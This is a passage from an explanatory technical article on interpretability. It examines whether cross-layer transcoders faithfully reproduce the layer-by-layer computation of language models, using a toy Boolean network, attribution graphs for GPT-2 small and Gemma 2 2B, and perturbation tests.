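The difference appears when a researcher changes a value between the layers. For the input (1, −1, 1, −1), e, g and i are all 1. If the researcher sets e to 0 before layer 1 reads it, the network computes ReLU(0 + 0 + 1 + 0 − 1), so i falls to 0. In the cross-layer transcoder, i stays at 1 because it is computed directly from the inputs.

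The example also shows that the analogy with sorting programs is incomplete. The cross-layer transcoder has the right state after both steps, but it computes both states from the original input. Matching every intermediate state therefore doesn't test whether each state caused the next.

### Why extra decoders cost so little

A cross-layer feature can write to many layers, and the usual sparsity penalty makes this cheap. In the version of Ameisen and colleagues, each active feature costs

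```
tanh( c · ‖W_dec‖ · activation )
```

where W_dec joins the feature's decoder vectors for all layers into one long vector. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of N layers, the joined vector has length √N. A feature that writes to four layers therefore has a decoder length of 2, while four separate features have a total length of 4.

The tanh function widens the gap. With c and the activation both set to 1, a feature that writes to one layer has a penalty of tanh(1), or 0.76. Adding decoders for three more layers raises the penalty to tanh(2), or 0.96. Using three more features instead would raise it to 3.05. A TopK transcoder limits only the number of active features, so it doesn't penalize the extra decoders.

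A transcoder can therefore activate fewer later features by using early ones, which are already active, to write the later layers' outputs as well. The researchers call the result depth collapse. In principle, a shallow network may need many more features than a deep one to compute the same function, which should discourage depth collapse. But cross-layer transcoders have very large dictionaries, and their training penalizes the number of active features, not the number available.

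However, the penalty may not fully explain the toy result. The trained transcoder had about two active features per input, while copies of the network's own five neurons would average 1.25 if constant terms could represent the inactive ones. In that case, training produced an unfaithful circuit even though a sparser, faithful one was possible.

The researchers think the most promising option is to penalize the sum of the decoder lengths instead of the length of the joined vector. They had not tried this, but a commenter on an early version of the work had tried it on Qwen 3 and saw little change in how active features were spread across layers. One possible reason is that the tanh function keeps a feature's total penalty from exceeding 1, even if its four decoder lengths add up to 4 inside the function.

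Another option is to let each feature write only to the next few layers. In a model with 80 layers, a limit of five layers per feature would also reduce the number of decoders from 3,240 to about 400. Features could still skip steps within those five layers, but not jump from the beginning of the model to the end.

### Evidence from GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B

Nobody knows the true circuit in a real language model, so the evidence for depth collapse is less direct. The researchers trained cross-layer and per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small, with 10,000 features per layer and about 12 to 15 of them active. In the cross-layer transcoder, layer 0 often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. The per-layer transcoders had a similar number of active features in every layer, even though the researchers trained all layers together in both cases.

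They also compared attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B, using publicly available per-layer and cross-layer transcoders. The inputs were memorised passages, ordinary sentences and prompts written for the purpose. With per-layer transcoders, the contribution to the top prediction built up roughly evenly from the first layer to the last. With the cross-layer transcoder, nearly all of it came from features in layers 0 and 1.

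Depth collapse would produce both results, but a faithful cross-layer transcoder would show some of the same pattern. It is meant to represent a persistent feature once, at the layer where the feature first appears, which also moves activity toward early layers. The researchers acknowledge that a feature persisting from layer 0 to layer 10 can look identical to a shortcut past the layers in between.

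Ameisen and colleagues had already noticed the risk in their graphs for the prompt about countries and capitals. In the per-layer graph, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce each other from layer to layer. The cross-layer graph shows none of this, so it is unfaithful if the original model behaves as the per-layer graph does.

The most detailed case concerns the MIT License, a short text that accompanies a great deal of software. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" with near certainty. The two kinds of transcoder suggest different explanations:

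| | Per-layer transcoders | Cross-layer transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Late features behind "sell" | One group for any form of "sell", another for verbs in the present tense | A group for forms of "sell", and a feature for the commas in this list |
| Where their input comes from | General features for "and/or", verb lists and software licences, plus some tokens specific to this licence | Mostly features in layers 0 and 1 that respond to single tokens or are always active |
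| Apparent explanation | General grammar with a small memorised correction | Memorisation alone |

The researchers tested whether the present-tense features were real. The features activated as expected on 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs, and on none of 20 control prompts. Steering the model against these features changed its prediction from "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on an invented licence that the model could not have memorised. The researchers found no counterpart to these features in the cross-layer graph.

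This is good evidence that the model can use a general representation of verb form and that the cross-layer graph leaves it out. It is weaker evidence about why the graph leaves it out. As one commenter pointed out, the cross-layer transcoder may simply have missed a feature. The researchers also report, without explaining why, that cross-layer transcoders fail on memorised sequences, so a licence may be an unusually bad test case for them. They accept that the cross-layer account could be right, with the per-layer transcoders adding structure that the model doesn't use.

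Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for the same problem in the weights of two public cross-layer transcoders, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The more a feature relied on its decoders for later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93 depending on the layer and model. They take this as preliminary evidence that the connections across layers are unfaithful. But a feature that correctly combines the computations of several MLPs would not resemble a single neuron either.

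A replacement can also be compared with the model on a task whose mechanism is partly known. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 small should continue with a number above 11. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had found neurons that raise the scores of later years and lower those of earlier ones, whatever the starting year. In Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, a cross-layer transcoder with about 590,000 features had interpretable ones for this task, but they split the computation differently from the neurons.

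One feature promoted large numbers, especially those above 60, with no clear dependence on the starting year. Another was active only for starting years from 6 to 14 and promoted numbers from just above 10 to about 30. Together, such features could produce the right answer for each starting year even if none of them makes the general comparison that the neurons make. However, Goodfire chose the features from a graph for one prompt and measured the effect of each separately, so a fuller analysis might find that the features make this comparison in combination.

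### Whether only wrong predictions matter

A commenter on the Boolean example objected that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about new inputs. They suggested testing the cross-layer transcoder on inputs other than 1 and −1, where a lookup table might fail.

One of the researchers agreed that the test would be interesting but replied that faithfulness requires more. Two models could both multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. They would give the same answer for every input, but a description of how one multiplies would be false of the other.

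The Boolean network itself shows how far such agreement can go. A single layer can compute its final answer as

```
i = sum of ReLU( ±(a − b) ± (c − d) − 3 )   over the four choices of signs
```

For all inputs between −1 and 1, including fractions, this gives exactly the same i as the two-layer network. For example, both give 0.5 for (0.5, −1, 1, −1). The transcoder the researchers trained may not generalise so well, but one that did would pass the commenter's test and still skip a step. Deleting e between the layers would change the network's answer but not this one.

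How much this matters depends on how the explanation will be used. A one-step account is good enough for predicting the network's answers within that range, but not for changing the answer by editing e or for monitoring e as a sign of what the network is about to do. The commenter's position is close to the researchers' if an explanation must also predict the effects of such changes to the activations.

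### Perturbation tests

Ameisen and colleagues tested predictions of this kind on their 18-layer model. They started with the local replacement model, in which error nodes make all activations on a prompt match the original's. They then changed the activations at one token in both models, ran both forward, and subtracted the activations of an unchanged run to get the effect of the change at every later layer. This test compares the models' internal states, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues scored their adversarial removals by the final output.

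One layer after the change, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. At that similarity, even the best rescaling of one vector leaves 1 − 0.8², or 36%, of the other's squared length unexplained. The error of about 40% is only slightly above this minimum, so the replacement gets the size of the effect roughly right after one layer, and most of the error is in its direction.

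The discrepancies grew significantly over further layers. The direction of the effect became gradually less accurate, and its size could be badly wrong, more so with larger dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the fixed normalisation causes this. In the original model, a change that lengthens the residual stream also increases the number that normalisation divides by, which dampens the effect on later blocks. The local replacement model keeps dividing by the old number, so it lacks this dampening.

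The results depend on the kind of change. The researchers also added random directions and the encoder directions of features, but they consider a change to an earlier feature the most realistic test. Random directions may have little effect on the model, and the replacement is most sensitive to encoder directions.

Per-layer transcoders had broadly similar cosine similarities to cross-layer transcoders. Their squared error was lower one layer after the change, but in the largest dictionaries it grew slightly faster over several layers. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that shorter paths may reduce this build-up of error in cross-layer transcoders. If depth collapse were severe in this model, cross-layer transcoders should do clearly worse, because they would fail to capture effects that pass from one layer to the next. They did not do clearly worse, which is some evidence against a severe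 collapse, though an average over many changes could hide one in particular circuits.

In a second test, Ameisen and colleagues checked whether attribution graphs predict the effects of removing features. On 20 prompts, they removed each feature in the graph in turn and measured how much each later feature's activation changed in the original model. The rank correlation between these changes and the influence shown in the graph was 0.72. A feature's influence along all paths also predicted its effect on the output better than its direct connection to the output or its activation strength did.

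The correlation is encouraging, but some of it is nearly guaranteed by how the test works. Suppose feature A has a direct connection to feature B. To remove A, the researcher subtracts its decoder vector from the original model's residual stream, then measures B by applying B's encoder to the result. If attention patterns are fixed and normalisation is ignored, B's input loses exactly the contribution that the graph attributes to A, because the graph calculates that contribution from the same activation, decoder and encoder. This match would occur whatever the model's own MLPs do, so it is not evidence that the model uses the connection. The test is informative about indirect effects, such as when the graph shows that A activates B and B activates C, because the change in C depends on how the original model's MLPs respond to the change in its activations.

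In the test that gave the 0.72 correlation, Ameisen and colleagues fixed the MLP outputs at precomputed values in the removed feature's layer and the next two layers. Features that read from the residual stream in these layers would respond almost as the graph predicts regardless of the mechanism. The correlation for knock-on effects alone could be lower, but they don't report it separately.

They fix the outputs because a cross-layer feature is awkward to remove. If it writes to layers 2 and 3, the obvious method is to subtract its vector at both. But in the original model, the output of layer 2 may partly cause the output of layer 3. Subtracting the vector at layer 2 would then already reduce the one at layer 3, so subtracting both would count the same effect twice. The Boolean example has the same ambiguity, because the transcoder represents steps as parallel that the model may perform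 in sequence.

The interventions in Ameisen and colleagues' case studies are less exact. They usually changed whole groups of features, tried several layers, and kept the layer with the largest effect. They often had to set features to negative multiples of their original activation before the prediction changed noticeably. For instance, when the model completed an acronym with "DAG", suppressing the feature for an A in the middle had only a minor effect at a strength of −1 but a visible one at −5. They conclude that their circuits may be accurate at a very coarse level, but that the details could be improved substantially.
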